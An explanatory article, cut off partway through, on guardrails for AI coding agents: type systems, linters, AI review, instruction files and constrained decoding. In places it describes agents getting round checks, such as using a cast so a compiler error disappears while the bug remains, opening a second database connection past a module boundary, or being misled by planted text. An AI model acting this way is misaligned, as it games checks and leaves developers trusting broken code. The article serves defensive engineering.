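# Layered guardrails for AI coding agents: types, automated checks, AI review and written instructions

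## What coding agents do and the four kinds of control

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, reading a codebase, editing files, running commands and reacting to the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security advice for programmers, lists what such agents do by themselves in 2026: run shell commands, install packages, edit files, run tests, use the network and push their work to repositories. Many developers leave "auto-accept" switched on, which gives the agent all of the developer's permissions with very little oversight.

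Teams that work this way surround the agent with controls, which fall into four kinds, or tiers. Structural controls are types, interfaces and module boundaries that make a wrong program impossible to express or compile. Mechanical controls are automated checks with fixed rules, such as tests. Judgement controls are reviews by a language model. Guidance is text that the agent reads, with nothing in the text to enforce it. Which tier to use for a rule depends on how agents work and how each tier fails.

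### The agent's loop

Everything around the model in a coding agent (instructions, tools, checks, feedback) is called the harness. The OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes how it works in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The turn ends when the model replies without requesting a tool call. In Anthropic's example, a user tells Claude Code to fix the failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again.

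A coding agent can work with very little code around the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is a command line. Yet its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The scores are self-reported and come from different models at different dates, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but they suggest that the ability to finish a task comes mostly from the model.

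The bare loop, however, doesn't check the work. The turn ends when the model stops calling tools, so the model determines when the work is finished. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that the loop should instead stop when the required checks pass or further attempts bring no improvement. This is easy to arrange because compiler errors and failed tests enter the prompt as text, just as file contents do. In *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026), the developer Mitchell Hashimoto reports that an agent with a way to verify its work fixes its own mistakes more often than not. That is one programmer's experience, but most of the controls in the mechanical tier rely on the same effect.

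### What the agent can see

A model can handle only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one call. This limit is called the context window, and it covers both the prompt and the model's output. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and each one adds text to the prompt. When the conversation nears the limit, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with something shorter. Anthropic warns in its documentation that compaction may remove detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and recommends putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session.

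A larger gap is the information that never enters the context window. Ryan Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product with no hand-written code. The team concluded that anything the agent could not reach in its context "effectively doesn't exist" for it, including decisions in chat threads, shared documents and people's heads. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, compares the agent with a human developer, who has absorbed a team's conventions over the years and knows which technical debt the organisation tolerates and why. A coding agent, she writes, doesn't know "which convention is load-bearing and which is just habit". Much of the work of building guardrails is putting what people know into a form that the agent can read or a tool can check.

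### More code than people can read

After five months, Lopopolo's team had about a million lines of code and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes that others can inspect before they join the main code). Three engineers did most of this, though the team later grew to seven. To read all the code, each of the three would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day, including weekends, not counting code that the agents wrote and later replaced. Human capacity to check quality became the bottleneck. The team made human review of pull requests optional and gave almost all reviewing to agents.

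Anthropic reports something similar from a more conventional engineering organisation. According to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer tripled in a year, and reviewers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them carefully. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced an AI reviewer.

Both companies sell coding agents, and Anthropic published its numbers when launching a paid review service. The rise from 16% to 54% also doesn't show how many defects people had been overlooking, since some pull requests need no comment. But the basic problem exists whatever the exact figures are, because a team can run more agents whenever it likes and its members don't read any faster. In *Agentic Code Quality*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) writes that he still reviews code himself but chooses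 where to rely on automated constraints instead.

### One rule in four tiers

Suppose a web shop requires code that answers browser requests to access the database only through a single module, the order store. This module checks whether the customer may see the data. The shop's developers could put this rule in any of the four tiers.

- **Structural:** they make the database connection private to the order store. Code elsewhere has no name by which to refer to the connection, so a request handler that tries to use it does not compile.
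- **Mechanical:** they add a linter, a program that scans source code for forbidden patterns. It fails the build when any file in the request-handling folder imports the database library.
- **Judgement:** an AI reviewer reads each change and considers whether, say, a new helper function amounts to a way round the permission check.
- **Guidance:** they write in AGENTS.md, an instruction file that many agents load, "Request handlers go through the order store, never straight to the database."

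The tiers overlap in practice. Lopopolo's team enforces rules of this kind with custom linters and includes repair instructions in their error messages, so the agent gets guidance from a mechanical check when it needs it. Sandboxes and permission prompts, by contrast, limit what an agent may do to the machine it runs on, and an agent can still write bad code within those limits.

### Misses, false alarms and determinism

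Every check can make two kinds of error. A miss is a defect that the check lets through, and a false alarm is acceptable code that the check flags. The web shop's linter misses a query made through another library that nobody thought to forbid. It raises a false alarm if a harmless maintenance script in the same folder imports the database library.

A check is deterministic if it gives the same verdict every time on the same code. A deterministic check can still be wrong, and the linter will overlook the same query and complain about the same script on every run. But if a complaint goes away after an agent edits the code, the agent can conclude that the edit removed it. When an AI reviewer reports a problem in one review but not the next, the problem may be gone, or the reviewer may have overlooked it the second time.

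Mechanical controls are mostly deterministic, but some tests are flaky, meaning that they pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code, often because of timing. Lopopolo's team frequently reruns such tests rather than letting them hold up a change. *Code as Agent Harness* allows for this when it describes compilers, linters and tests as "deterministic or at least reproducible enough" to steer an agent.

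Misses are much harder to count than false alarms, because people see false alarms and can object to them. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. This figure counts only the false alarms that engineers marked, so a reviewer could score perfectly by reporting only obvious bugs and missing the rest. Böckeler leaves open how to tell whether a check that never fires indicates good code or an inadequate check. She also names problems that neither fixed rules nor AI review catch reliably, including misdiagnosed faults, unnecessary features and misunderstood instructions. Adding a second control helps only to the extent that it catches what the first misses, as the section on how the four tiers combine discusses.

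### Four properties that a single ranking merges

Several published rankings order the tiers from weak to strong, but they disagree about the order. This is partly because "strong" can refer to at least four things: when a control acts, how fast it runs, whether it is deterministic, and whether it makes a violation impossible, blocks it or only discourages it.

| Tier | When it acts | How fast it runs | Deterministic? | What happens to a violation |
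|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | When the code compiles, though the types also steer the agent as it writes | Usually seconds to minutes | Yes | Impossible, unless the agent uses an escape hatch such as a cast |
| Mechanical | After an edit, before a commit or on a build server | Milliseconds to hours | Mostly | Blocked if the check is a gate, otherwise discouraged |
| Judgement | After the agent has written the code | Often minutes | No | Discouraged by default, blocked if the team builds a gate |
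| Guidance | Before and during the writing | No running time, but it takes up context | It gives no verdict | Discouraged |

Guidance is the first of the four controls to act, and the weakest. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says that Claude follows an instruction "most of the time" but may fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file contains text that someone planted to mislead it. It therefore advises that a real guardrail has to be deterministic. *GenAI-based development platform* (2026), an account of one developer's own harness, gives the same reason for surrounding agents with deterministic checks. Hashimoto had more success with written instructions. Each line in the AGENTS.md of his project Ghostty addresses some bad behaviour he had seen in an agent, and he reports that the file fixed nearly all of it. But his examples are of an agent running the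 wrong command or finding the wrong programming interface, where an occasional relapse wastes a minute. The same success rate would be poor for a rule about customers' data.

Böckeler says that deterministic controls run in milliseconds to seconds and that AI-based ones are slower, which is true of linters but not of every mechanical check. A suite of browser tests that runs for an hour takes three times as long as Anthropic's managed AI review, which averages 20 minutes. Böckeler herself places mutation testing after integration, alongside the broader AI reviews, because both use too many resources to run on every change. In mutation testing, a tool plants small faults in a program to see whether the tests catch them.

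Whether a control is deterministic is also separate from whether it is binding. By default, Anthropic's AI review finishes with a neutral result and cannot block a merge. However, a team can write a script that reads the number of serious findings and blocks the merge if it is above zero, which makes the review binding even though its verdict might differ on another run. A linter that only prints warnings is deterministic but not binding. *Position* (2026), a paper on the shortcomings of coding benchmarks, reserves "verifier" for feedback that returns a pass or fail suitable for blocking, and treats the rest as information.

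Hooks are scripts that run automatically at fixed points, such as after an edit. According to Anthropic, they are useful because they make an action happen every time instead of depending on the model to choose it. However, some of Claude Code's hooks leave the decision to a language model, so the result can vary even though the hook always runs.

When a structural control makes a mistake "impossible", the agent can still type the line that queries the database, but the compiler rejects it. The control therefore acts after the code is written, as a test does. Unlike a test, it keeps the mistake out of every running program, so nobody has to think of a case that would expose it.

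### Where the ideas come from

Most of these controls are older than coding agents. Red Hat (2026) recounts that its engineers set up custom linting and strict architectural boundaries to keep human developers aligned during a large user interface migration, and later found that the same boundaries suited AI assistants. The word "harness" also predates generative AI. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), programmers already spoke of a "test harness", and in machine learning the word usually meant a suite for evaluating models.

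The current meaning of "harness" spread within a few weeks. In January 2026, Bolin used the word for the part of Codex that runs the loop. On 5 February, Hashimoto proposed the term "harness engineering" for the habit of responding to each agent mistake by adding a line to AGENTS.md or programming a tool to stop the agent from repeating it. Lopopolo's article, with the term in its title, followed on 11 February. By 17 February, Böckeler (2026) had described the term as two weeks old in *Harness Engineering* and noted that Lopopolo's text used the word "harness" only once. Barbaste and colleagues credit Trivedy, a writer at the software company LangChain, with the first proper definition and with popularising the formula "agent = model + harness".

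In April Böckeler replaced her memo with a fuller scheme that combines two distinctions to give four kinds of control. The first is between guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which observe afterwards and help it correct itself. The second is between computational controls, which are deterministic programs, and inferential controls, which depend on a language model's interpretation.

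| | Guides (before) | Sensors (after) |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Language servers, codemods | Type checkers, linters, tests |
| Inferential | AGENTS.md, reference documents | Review agents |

Three of the four tiers fit clearly into Böckeler's grid. Guidance matches her inferential guides, judgement controls match her inferential sensors, and mechanical controls match her computational sensors. Structural controls have no cell of their own. She counts type checkers as sensors alongside linters, but treats strong typing and clear module boundaries as features that make a codebase easier to control, which she calls "harnessability". Her computational guides, in turn, have no matching tier. They include language servers, which show the agent where a function is defined and what type it has, and codemods, which rewrite code automatically according to a recipe. These tools make a correct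 result more likely without forbidding anything.

Her grid does not record what happens to a violation, so a linter that warns and a linter that blocks share a cell. The four tiers emphasize this by separating mistakes that cannot compile from mistakes that somebody has to detect, but they leave out tools that only help.

Controls can also be sorted in other ways. Osmani sorts constraints by timing, into those that shape work before it begins, those that give feedback while the agent works and those that decide whether the output ships. *Position* sorts feedback by scope, latency and trust. In the system it describes, strict linting is in the inner loop, mutation testing and daily AI reviews of the architecture are in the middle loop, and production incidents are in the outer loop. This arrangement helps a team see how soon an agent will get feedback on a mistake, but it is less useful for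 deciding whether code containing that mistake should be able to compile.

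## Types and interfaces that rule out mistakes

A type records what kind of value a piece of code handles, such as a number, a piece of text or a list of orders. In a statically typed language, a type checker (usually part of the compiler) reads the program before it runs and rejects code that uses a value in a way its type does not allow. This catches errors such as subtracting a name from a date, without extra work. A team can also define its own types so that code that breaks one of the team's rules fails to compile. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, can show how this works in the web shop.

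### Distinct types for values that look alike

Many programs store both user IDs and order IDs as strings, meaning plain text, so a function that expects one will accept the other. The remedy is to give each its own type:

```ts
type UserId  = string & { readonly __kind: "UserId" };
type OrderId = string & { readonly __kind: "OrderId" };

declare function lastOrder(id: UserId): Promise<Order>;
declare function cancelOrder(id: OrderId): Promise<void>;
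```

TypeScript programmers call these branded types. The `__kind` label exists only for the type checker, so at run time both values are ordinary strings. Haskell has had a keyword for the same idea, `newtype`, since 1996.

Camunda, which sells software for automating business processes, builds such types into its client libraries. Camunda's *Strongly-Typed Domain Keys* describes the C# version, in which code does not compile if it passes a user task's key to a function that expects a process definition's key. Both keys are strings of digits, such as 2251799813686749, so a reviewer could not tell them apart by sight. In the JavaScript library, according to Camunda, code cannot use a plain string as a process ID, but it can use a process ID wherever a function takes a plain string, so logging and printing work as before.

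Descriptive type names also help. Logic's *AI Is Forcing Us To Write Good Code*, an account by a six-person software team, recommends names such as `UserId` and `SignedWebhookPayload` because the names show what a value is and a model can search the codebase for them. These types also serve as guidance that cannot go out of date without breaking the build.

### From a wrong edit to its repair

Suppose a user asks the agent for a button that cancels a customer's last order, and the agent writes:

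```ts
const order = await lastOrder(customer.id);
await cancelOrder(customer.id);
```

If both IDs are plain strings, this compiles. The shop then looks for an order with the customer's ID, finds none, and cancels nothing. A test would reveal the fault only if somebody had written one for this button. With the branded types, the compiler prints:

```
src/support.ts(42,19): error TS2345: Argument of type 'UserId'
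is not assignable to parameter of type 'OrderId'.
```

The harness adds this text to the prompt. It includes the file, the line, the type the code supplied and the type the function needs. The agent looks for an `OrderId` nearby, finds `order.id`, changes the second line and runs the compiler again. The compiler reports no error this time, and the agent moves on to the tests.

*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) reports 948 programs with compilation errors from models working alone and 334 from models that could call a compiler. References to undefined names fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%. These figures cover only compilation, and a program that compiles can still do the wrong thing. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that pointing out an error brings limited improvement when the model lacks the context to resolve it. An error message that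 names both mismatched types supplies much of that context.

The agent could also have silenced the compiler by writing `customer.id as unknown as OrderId`. This is a cast, an instruction to treat a value as another type without checking it. The error disappears, as it would after a real fix, but the bug remains.

### Types with no room for invalid states

Suppose the shop records payments with three booleans (true-or-false values) called `pending`, `paid` and `failed`. Three booleans allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and only three of these make sense. The other five include a payment that has both succeeded and failed, and any function can create one by setting a flag and forgetting to clear another. A sum type lists the valid states instead:

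```ts
type Payment =
  | { state: "pending" }
  | { state: "paid"; receipt: string }
  | { state: "failed"; reason: string };
```

A payment is now in exactly one state, and only a paid one has a receipt. Code that reads `payment.receipt` without first checking for the `"paid"` state does not compile.

The type also helps when the design changes. If an agent adds a `"refunded"` state, every function that must return a result for each state stops compiling under TypeScript's strict settings until it handles the new one. The compiler's errors list places to update, including files the agent has never opened, which is valuable when the codebase is too large for the context window.

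The research language Hope had sum types in 1980. Around 2010, Yaron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street popularised the technique with the slogan "make illegal states unrepresentable".

### Checking data once, where it enters

A type checker cannot see data that arrives while the program runs, such as a web request. The program has to inspect that data itself, and the question is where. If every function does its own checking, an agent that adds a function has to remember to check as well. The alternative is to convert the data at the point of entry into a type that only checked values can have:

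```ts
function parseOrderId(raw: unknown): OrderId {
  if (typeof raw !== "string" || !/^ord_[0-9]{8}$/.test(raw)) {
    throw new Error("Expected an order ID such as ord_00001234");
  }
  return raw as OrderId;
}
```

The programmer Alexis King gave this approach its usual name in the 2019 essay *Parse, Don't Validate*. A validator returns only yes or no, which leaves the rest of the program with no record of the check, while a parser returns a value whose type is that record. The function above ends with a cast, but it checks the value immediately beforehand, and it can be the only place in the program that needs a cast. Fairmint's *Branded types*, the documentation for a TypeScript library, likewise advises calling the constructors where untrusted strings arrive, for instance from web data or environment variables.

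Larger objects can protect themselves in a similar way. A discount in the shop must lie between 0 and 100 per cent:

```ts
class Discount {
  private constructor(private readonly percent: number) {}

  static of(percent: number): Discount {
    if (!(percent >= 0 && percent <= 100)) throw new RangeError("Use 0 to 100");
    return new Discount(percent);
  }

  applyTo(price: number) { return price * (1 - this.percent / 100); }
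}
```

Because the constructor is private, `new Discount(150)` does not compile outside the class, and other code has to create discounts through `Discount.of`, which performs the check. The `percent` field has to be private too. TypeScript compares objects by their shape, so if the class had only public members, any object with the same members would pass as a `Discount`. If an agent makes `percent` public, the class still compiles, but other code can bypass the check.

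The mistaken call `Discount.of(150)` still compiles and fails only when the program runs. The type guarantees only that any existing `Discount` has passed a check. This relies on code using a value only through the operations that the type's author provides, an idea that Barbara Liskov and Stephen Zilles described in 1974 under the name abstract data types.

### Interfaces that expose only safe operations

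The order store from the first section applies the same principle to a whole module:

```ts
// orderStore.ts
const db = connect(process.env.DATABASE_URL);    // not exported

export function ordersFor(customer: SignedInCustomer): Promise<Order[]> {
  return db.query("select * from orders where customer_id = $1", [customer.id]);
}
```

The connection stays private, and `ordersFor` takes a `SignedInCustomer`, which only the login module can create, so a request handler cannot fetch orders before somebody has logged in. It also cannot fetch everybody's orders, because no function returns them. In 1972, David Parnas argued that modules should hide their internals so that a team could change one part of a program without understanding the rest. An agent benefits similarly, because it can use the store correctly after reading one line of it.

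An agent can still bypass this boundary by importing the database library in another file and opening a second connection with the same address. Preventing this requires either a linter rule that restricts imports or a separate process that alone holds the password.

Some safe interfaces make a mistake easier to avoid without making it impossible. Starting the package manager npm from a program works differently on Windows than on other systems, and careless handling of its arguments there is a security risk. Camunda's command-line tool, c8ctl, gives its plugins a function that runs npm on any system. According to Camunda's *Extend c8ctl with plugins*, on Windows the function puts every argument in quotation marks and rejects any it can't pass safely, such as one containing a line break. A plugin can still start npm directly, but an agent that finds the function has no reason to, and using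 the function avoids a mistake that tests on a Mac would never catch.

### A registry that refuses incomplete entries

Adding a feature often means changing several places at once. A new command needs code to run, an entry in the help text and a list of the flags (options) that it accepts. An agent that writes the code and forgets the help text leaves a program that works but that nobody can discover. A registry puts all the parts of an entry into one type:

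```ts
type CommandName = "list" | "deploy" | "cancel";

interface Command {
  description: string;
  flags: Flag[];
  run(args: string[]): Promise<void>;
}

const commands: Record<CommandName, Command> = { /* one entry per name */ };
```

The registry does not compile if the agent adds `"refund"` to the names without adding an entry for it, or adds an entry without a description. The program can then generate its help text from the registry, so no command can be missing from the help text. An empty or false description would still compile, because the type only requires a string.

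c8ctl is an interesting case because its developers build it largely with language models. Cyriac (2026), in *The Orchestrators*, interviews Josh Wulf, who became its core maintainer in April 2026. Colleagues add features at high speed with the help of models, while Wulf restructures the code so that it can absorb them safely. The interview appears on Camunda's own site and contains no defect figures, and Camunda's *Command reference* still describes the tool as an alpha version that is unsuitable for production. The reference does show the regularity that such a registry aims for. It lists commands in a common format, with the type and description of each flag and whether the user must supply it.

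The contract for plugins is looser. A plugin must export an object called `commands` that contains a function for each command, but descriptions are optional. A plugin without them still works, but the help text lists its commands without explanation. By contrast, a Node.js guide to its documentation tool, doc-kit, defines an interface that requires each command to have a name, a description, a set of options and an action. But the guide's sample command is a JavaScript file that names its type in a comment, so nothing enforces the requirement unless somebody runs a type checker.

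c8ctl also checks plugins as it loads them. A plugin can declare which versions of c8ctl it needs. If the installed version does not qualify, the installation command reports failure, and the plugin's commands refuse to run and print the version they require. Camunda keeps these commands visible because a missing command looks like a typing error. This is a good design for an agent too, which gets a reason it can act on. But the declaration is optional, and if c8ctl cannot interpret it, the tool prints a warning and runs the plugin anyway. A separate diagnostic command lists clashes between plugins and always exits with the code for success. An agent that looks only at the exit code will conclude that all is well.

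### Type errors in generated code

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average, 94% of the compilation errors in generated TypeScript were type errors and the other 6% were syntax errors. The study tested six open-weight models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on short, self-contained exercises. These models were much weaker than those in current coding agents.

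The 94% is a share of the programs that failed to compile, which are a small part of all failing programs. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same six models again. On one set of exercises, 98.1% of the solutions from the strongest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, compiled, but only 82.3% passed their tests. So about nine in ten of the failing programs compiled. The exercises mostly involve numbers, strings and lists, though, and have no user IDs to confuse with order IDs. In a codebase with richer types, more logical mistakes would also be type errors.

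Stricter languages produce more compilation errors. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) collected faulty programs that seven models wrote for 1,651 programming-contest problems. The models had no compiler for their first attempt.

| Language | Programs that failed to compile | Programs that failed while running |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 23,416 | 11,038 |
| C | 12,304 | 9,135 |
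| C++ | 9,953 | 5,605 |
| Java | 6,996 | 8,279 |

Rust has the strictest compiler of the four, so the first column partly counts mistakes that Rust caught early and the others did not. Rust also has the most failures at run time, although catching mistakes early should reduce them. Better detection may explain this too, because Rust stops a program that reads past the end of a list, whereas a C program may keep running with whatever data is in memory there. Error counts can't show whether a language causes mistakes or exposes them. The strongest models tested were GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open-weight GPT-oss-120b, so the totals are also a poor guide to how often a current agent's code fails to compile.

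Strictness does increase the number of attempts an agent needs. Mündler and colleagues cite an independent benchmark of harder tasks in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Rust programs failed to compile 27% of the time. In OCaml and Haskell, which have strict type systems and are scarce in training data, every model failed on 40% to 60% of the tasks.

### Typed and untyped languages compared

There is little direct evidence on whether agents do better work in typed languages. A proper test would give one agent the same tasks in typed and untyped versions of the same codebase. None of the studies above does that.

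Keeping to one agent matters because results can vary widely between agents. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one developer working with agents on a company's production code. Repairs made up 45.9% of the commits (saved sets of changes) during four weeks with Claude Opus, and 74.9% during the next four weeks with the open-weight model GLM in a different harness. The study was not randomized, so the change of agent may not explain the whole gap, but a gap that large could easily hide the effect of a language.

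Practitioners are less cautious. Logic argues that types reduce the number of actions the model can take, and advises against Python, even with type annotations, because it considers TypeScript's type system much better. The author reports having written Python for more than 20 years, but the article offers no measurements. The stronger argument for types is that an agent that runs the type checker will find out about any mistake that is a type error. How much this improves the finished software depends on how many mistakes a team can turn into type errors, and on how many of those its tests would have caught anyway.

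### Filtering tokens as the model writes

A compiler rejects a mistake after the agent has made it. Constrained decoding goes a step further and prevents the model from writing the mistake at all. A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a filter to this step:

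1. The software draws a token.
2. The filter checks whether the text so far, plus this token, could still grow into a valid program.
3. If it could, the software keeps the token and moves on to the next.
4. If not, the software sets that token's probability to zero, scales up the others so that they again add up to one, and draws again.

The filter must recognise valid prefixes, meaning text that can be continued into a valid program. An ordinary compiler cannot do this, because it checks complete programs and a half-written program is nearly always invalid. Recognising valid prefixes is fairly easy for grammar but hard for types, since the filter must determine whether a half-finished expression can still end up with the type its position requires.

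Mündler and colleagues solved this for a large part of TypeScript. One of their examples breaks off in the middle of a function call:

```ts
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

In the partial call `parseInt(num`, `num` is a number, but `parseInt` takes a string. Without a filter, the model CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is syntactically valid but causes a type error. The filter searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that turn one type into another. It finds a path from number to string through `.toString()`, so it blocks the comma and allows the full stop, and the model completes the call correctly.

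When the models wrote functions from a description, the filter reduced compilation errors by 75% on one set of exercises and by 56% on another. A perfect grammar filter would have reduced them by only 9% and 5%. The proportion of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, because most failing programs already compiled without the filter. This gain was 37% when the models repaired code that did not compile. Generation took 39% to 52% longer on average with the filter. Some compilation errors remained because, after the filter blocked its first choice, the model began to repeat itself and never finished the program.

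### When the filter makes results worse

Biagiola and colleagues applied the same filter to the same models and got the opposite result. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the exercises without the filter and 72.3% with it. Across all models and settings, the models passed more tests without the filter, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two comparisons.

A choice in the original evaluation probably explains much of the conflict. The filter covers only part of TypeScript, and Mündler and colleagues wanted to estimate what a full version would do, so they kept every program that compiled without the filter and used it only to regenerate the rest. This meant the filter could fix failed programs with no risk of breaking ones that already compiled, and each failed program also got a second attempt. Biagiola and colleagues instead used the filter on every program.

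The harm comes from the filter rejecting valid programs. One small model, working without the filter, wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the filter would have rejected 982 of them. For example, the filter does not support calls to a function defined further down the file, although TypeScript allows them. In one exercise, the model was about to call `isPalindrome` and define it afterwards. With the filter on, the model had already written `is` when the filter blocked the rest of the name, so it completed the word as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

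To test this explanation, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a configuration file format whose grammar is simple enough for a complete filter. They then removed one choice from the grammar, whether to put a space before an equals sign. The table gives the percentage of files that exactly matched the reference solution.

| Model | No filter | Complete filter | Filter that forbids the space |
|---|---|---|---|
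| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

A complete filter helps the smallest model a great deal but doesn't help the largest, because the largest makes almost no grammatical mistakes. Forbidding one meaningless space ruins the largest model's output. Further training on the filter's restrictions can reduce the damage. In the TypeScript experiment, this training raised Qwen-2.5-32B's filtered score from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unfiltered score of 82%.

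Even a filter that never rejects a valid program can lead a model away from its intended solution, because the filter acts on one token at a time. *AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine-learning library that moved its function for the rank of a matrix from `matrix_rank` to `linalg.matrix_rank`. The model gave the old name a probability of 57%, the new name 19%, and `matrix_power`, an unrelated function, 0.2%. Since `matrix_power` exists, the filter allowed the model to begin with `matrix_`. It then blocked `rank`, which had a 99.6% probability of coming next. Scaling up the small remaining probabilities made `matrix_power` the most likely result, at 58%.

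A programmer in this position would delete `matrix_` and try a different beginning. AdapTrack is likely to do the same when the filter removes most of the probability at some point. It aims to preserve the relative probabilities that the unfiltered model gave to valid programs. This improved accuracy over plain filtering by up to 39% on real code that used older library functions, and by up to 8% on general exercises. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) also combines constraints with search methods, some of which can backtrack, and reports consistent gains with small open-weight models in Python, SQL and Rust.

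### Why users of hosted agents seldom have this option

All of these methods need the model's probabilities for the next token. Mündler and colleagues point out that commercial services return only the chosen tokens, so customers can't run the filter themselves. The provider would have to run it on its own servers. Providers already do this for JSON, a common data format, where a customer can supply a schema and the output is certain to fit it. A type filter for a whole programming language, including the customer's own types, would be much more work.

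Teams that run an open-weight model themselves have access to the probabilities, but the TypeScript filter does not handle imports or types that the programmer has defined. Biagiola and colleagues note that this rules out tests on whole repositories, which are what coding agents work on. The filter also can't handle the types described earlier in this section, because programmers define those themselves.

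For most teams, the practical substitute is running the type checker in the agent's loop. The checker supports the whole language and can read every file. It reports errors only after the agent finishes an edit, so the agent can discard a bad start, which it cannot do under a token filter without backtracking.

### Escape hatches and data from outside

Nearly every type system has ways to bypass its checks. TypeScript has casts and the type `any`, which permits every operation, and Rust has `unsafe` blocks. Libraries can offer bypasses too. According to the documentation for Camunda's Rust library, `JobKey::try_new` checks the pattern and length of the text before creating a job key, while `JobKey::assume_exists` accepts any text, even "123". Programmers need such bypasses, for instance to load values they have already checked. The name `assume_exists` at least makes the assumption visible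 to reviewers and easy to search for.

An agent meets escape hatches in the examples it learns from. Camunda's guide to c8ctl plugins contains two ways of obtaining the object through which a plugin uses the tool. In one, the code allows for the object being absent and stops with a clear message if it is. In another, a cast asserts that the object is there:

```ts
const c8ctl = globalThis.c8ctl as C8ctlPluginRuntime;
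```

Both versions compile, but if the object is missing, the second crashes later and with a less helpful error. The compiler accepts the second version wherever an agent copies it, so a team that wants to forbid casts outside its parsing code needs a linter to enforce the ban.

Data from outside the program may not match its declared type, even if the code contains no casts. In TypeScript, the standard function for reading JSON returns `any`, so a programmer can label the result an `Order` and the compiler will accept the label without checking the data. Generated code makes such mismatches less likely. Logic generates typed clients from a formal description of its web interface, so that both ends use the same data shape, and adds database checks as a last defence against invalid records. Camunda's TypeScript library can also validate requests and responses at run time, an option controlled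 by one environment variable.

### Types that vanish at run time

In TypeScript and Python, types have no effect on a running program unless someone adds code to check them. Camunda's *Semantic Types* describes the Python version of its keys as variants of the ordinary string type. They work with any code that expects a string, and a type checker can tell them apart. Python itself ignores type annotations, so a function called with the wrong kind of key will run. Recent versions of Node.js similarly remove the types from TypeScript files and run the remaining code without checking types.

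The error message in the web shop example therefore appears only if the agent runs the type checker. An agent can edit the file, start the program and see it work without discovering the type error. In Rust or C#, the error would have prevented the program from starting. In more permissive languages, the structural control depends on a mechanical one, a build step that runs the type checker and blocks the change if the check fails.

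### Well-typed code with wrong logic

The `Discount` class rules out a discount of 150%, but an agent can still write `price * (this.percent / 100)`, which charges a customer with a 10% discount only 10% of the price. The code still type-checks. Types can prevent a mistake only if the wrong code combines different kinds of values than the right code does, and here both multiply a price by a number.

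A 2017 study by Zheng Gao, Christian Bird and Earl Barr estimated how many bugs type checking could catch in code written by people. They took bugs that JavaScript projects had already fixed, added type annotations to the faulty code, and found that TypeScript would have detected 15% of them. All of these bugs had been committed, so the figure excludes mistakes that programmers noticed at once. A team that designs its types around its own rules might do better than 15%, but it would still need tests and review to catch most bugs of this kind.

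### The cost of adding types to old code

All these techniques take the least work in new code. In an existing codebase, changing the type of an ID from string to `OrderId` causes an error at every place that still passes a string. Camunda's customers ran into this problem, and the company now supplies two versions of its JavaScript client. The strict one has distinct types for IDs, and the loose one, which Camunda recommends for existing code, accepts plain strings. A team can convert one part of its program at a time, though the parts that still use the loose client get no protection.

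Agents can do much of the conversion. According to *AgenticTyper* (2026), just asking a model to add types fails on a whole repository because the model cannot move between files, handle errors that cause further errors, or verify that the program still behaves as before. An agent with tools can attempt all three. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which a model annotates the code, the type checker Mypy checks it, and any errors go back to the model until Mypy reports none. Passing Mypy is a weak criterion by itself, because code would also pass if everything were annotated with Python's `Any`, which turns off type checking.

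AI models can fill in most missing type annotations correctly, but not all. In *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026), two systems used GPT-5.5 to restore annotations that had been removed from a tenth of the files in several Python projects. The better one, which combines the model with static analysis, got 93.1% right with 448 calls to the model, while the other got 92.7% right with 640. A wrong annotation can mislead later work, because an agent with no reason to doubt it may change correct code to match. People can more easily check the annotations on a few central types, such as IDs and payment states, than those on every variable in the program.

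## Linters and dependency rules

Like type checkers, linters analyze code without running it, but a team can give them rules about code that the language allows, such as casts.

### From source text to message

Suppose the agent in the web shop silences the compiler with a double cast:

```ts
await cancelOrder(customer.id as unknown as OrderId);
```

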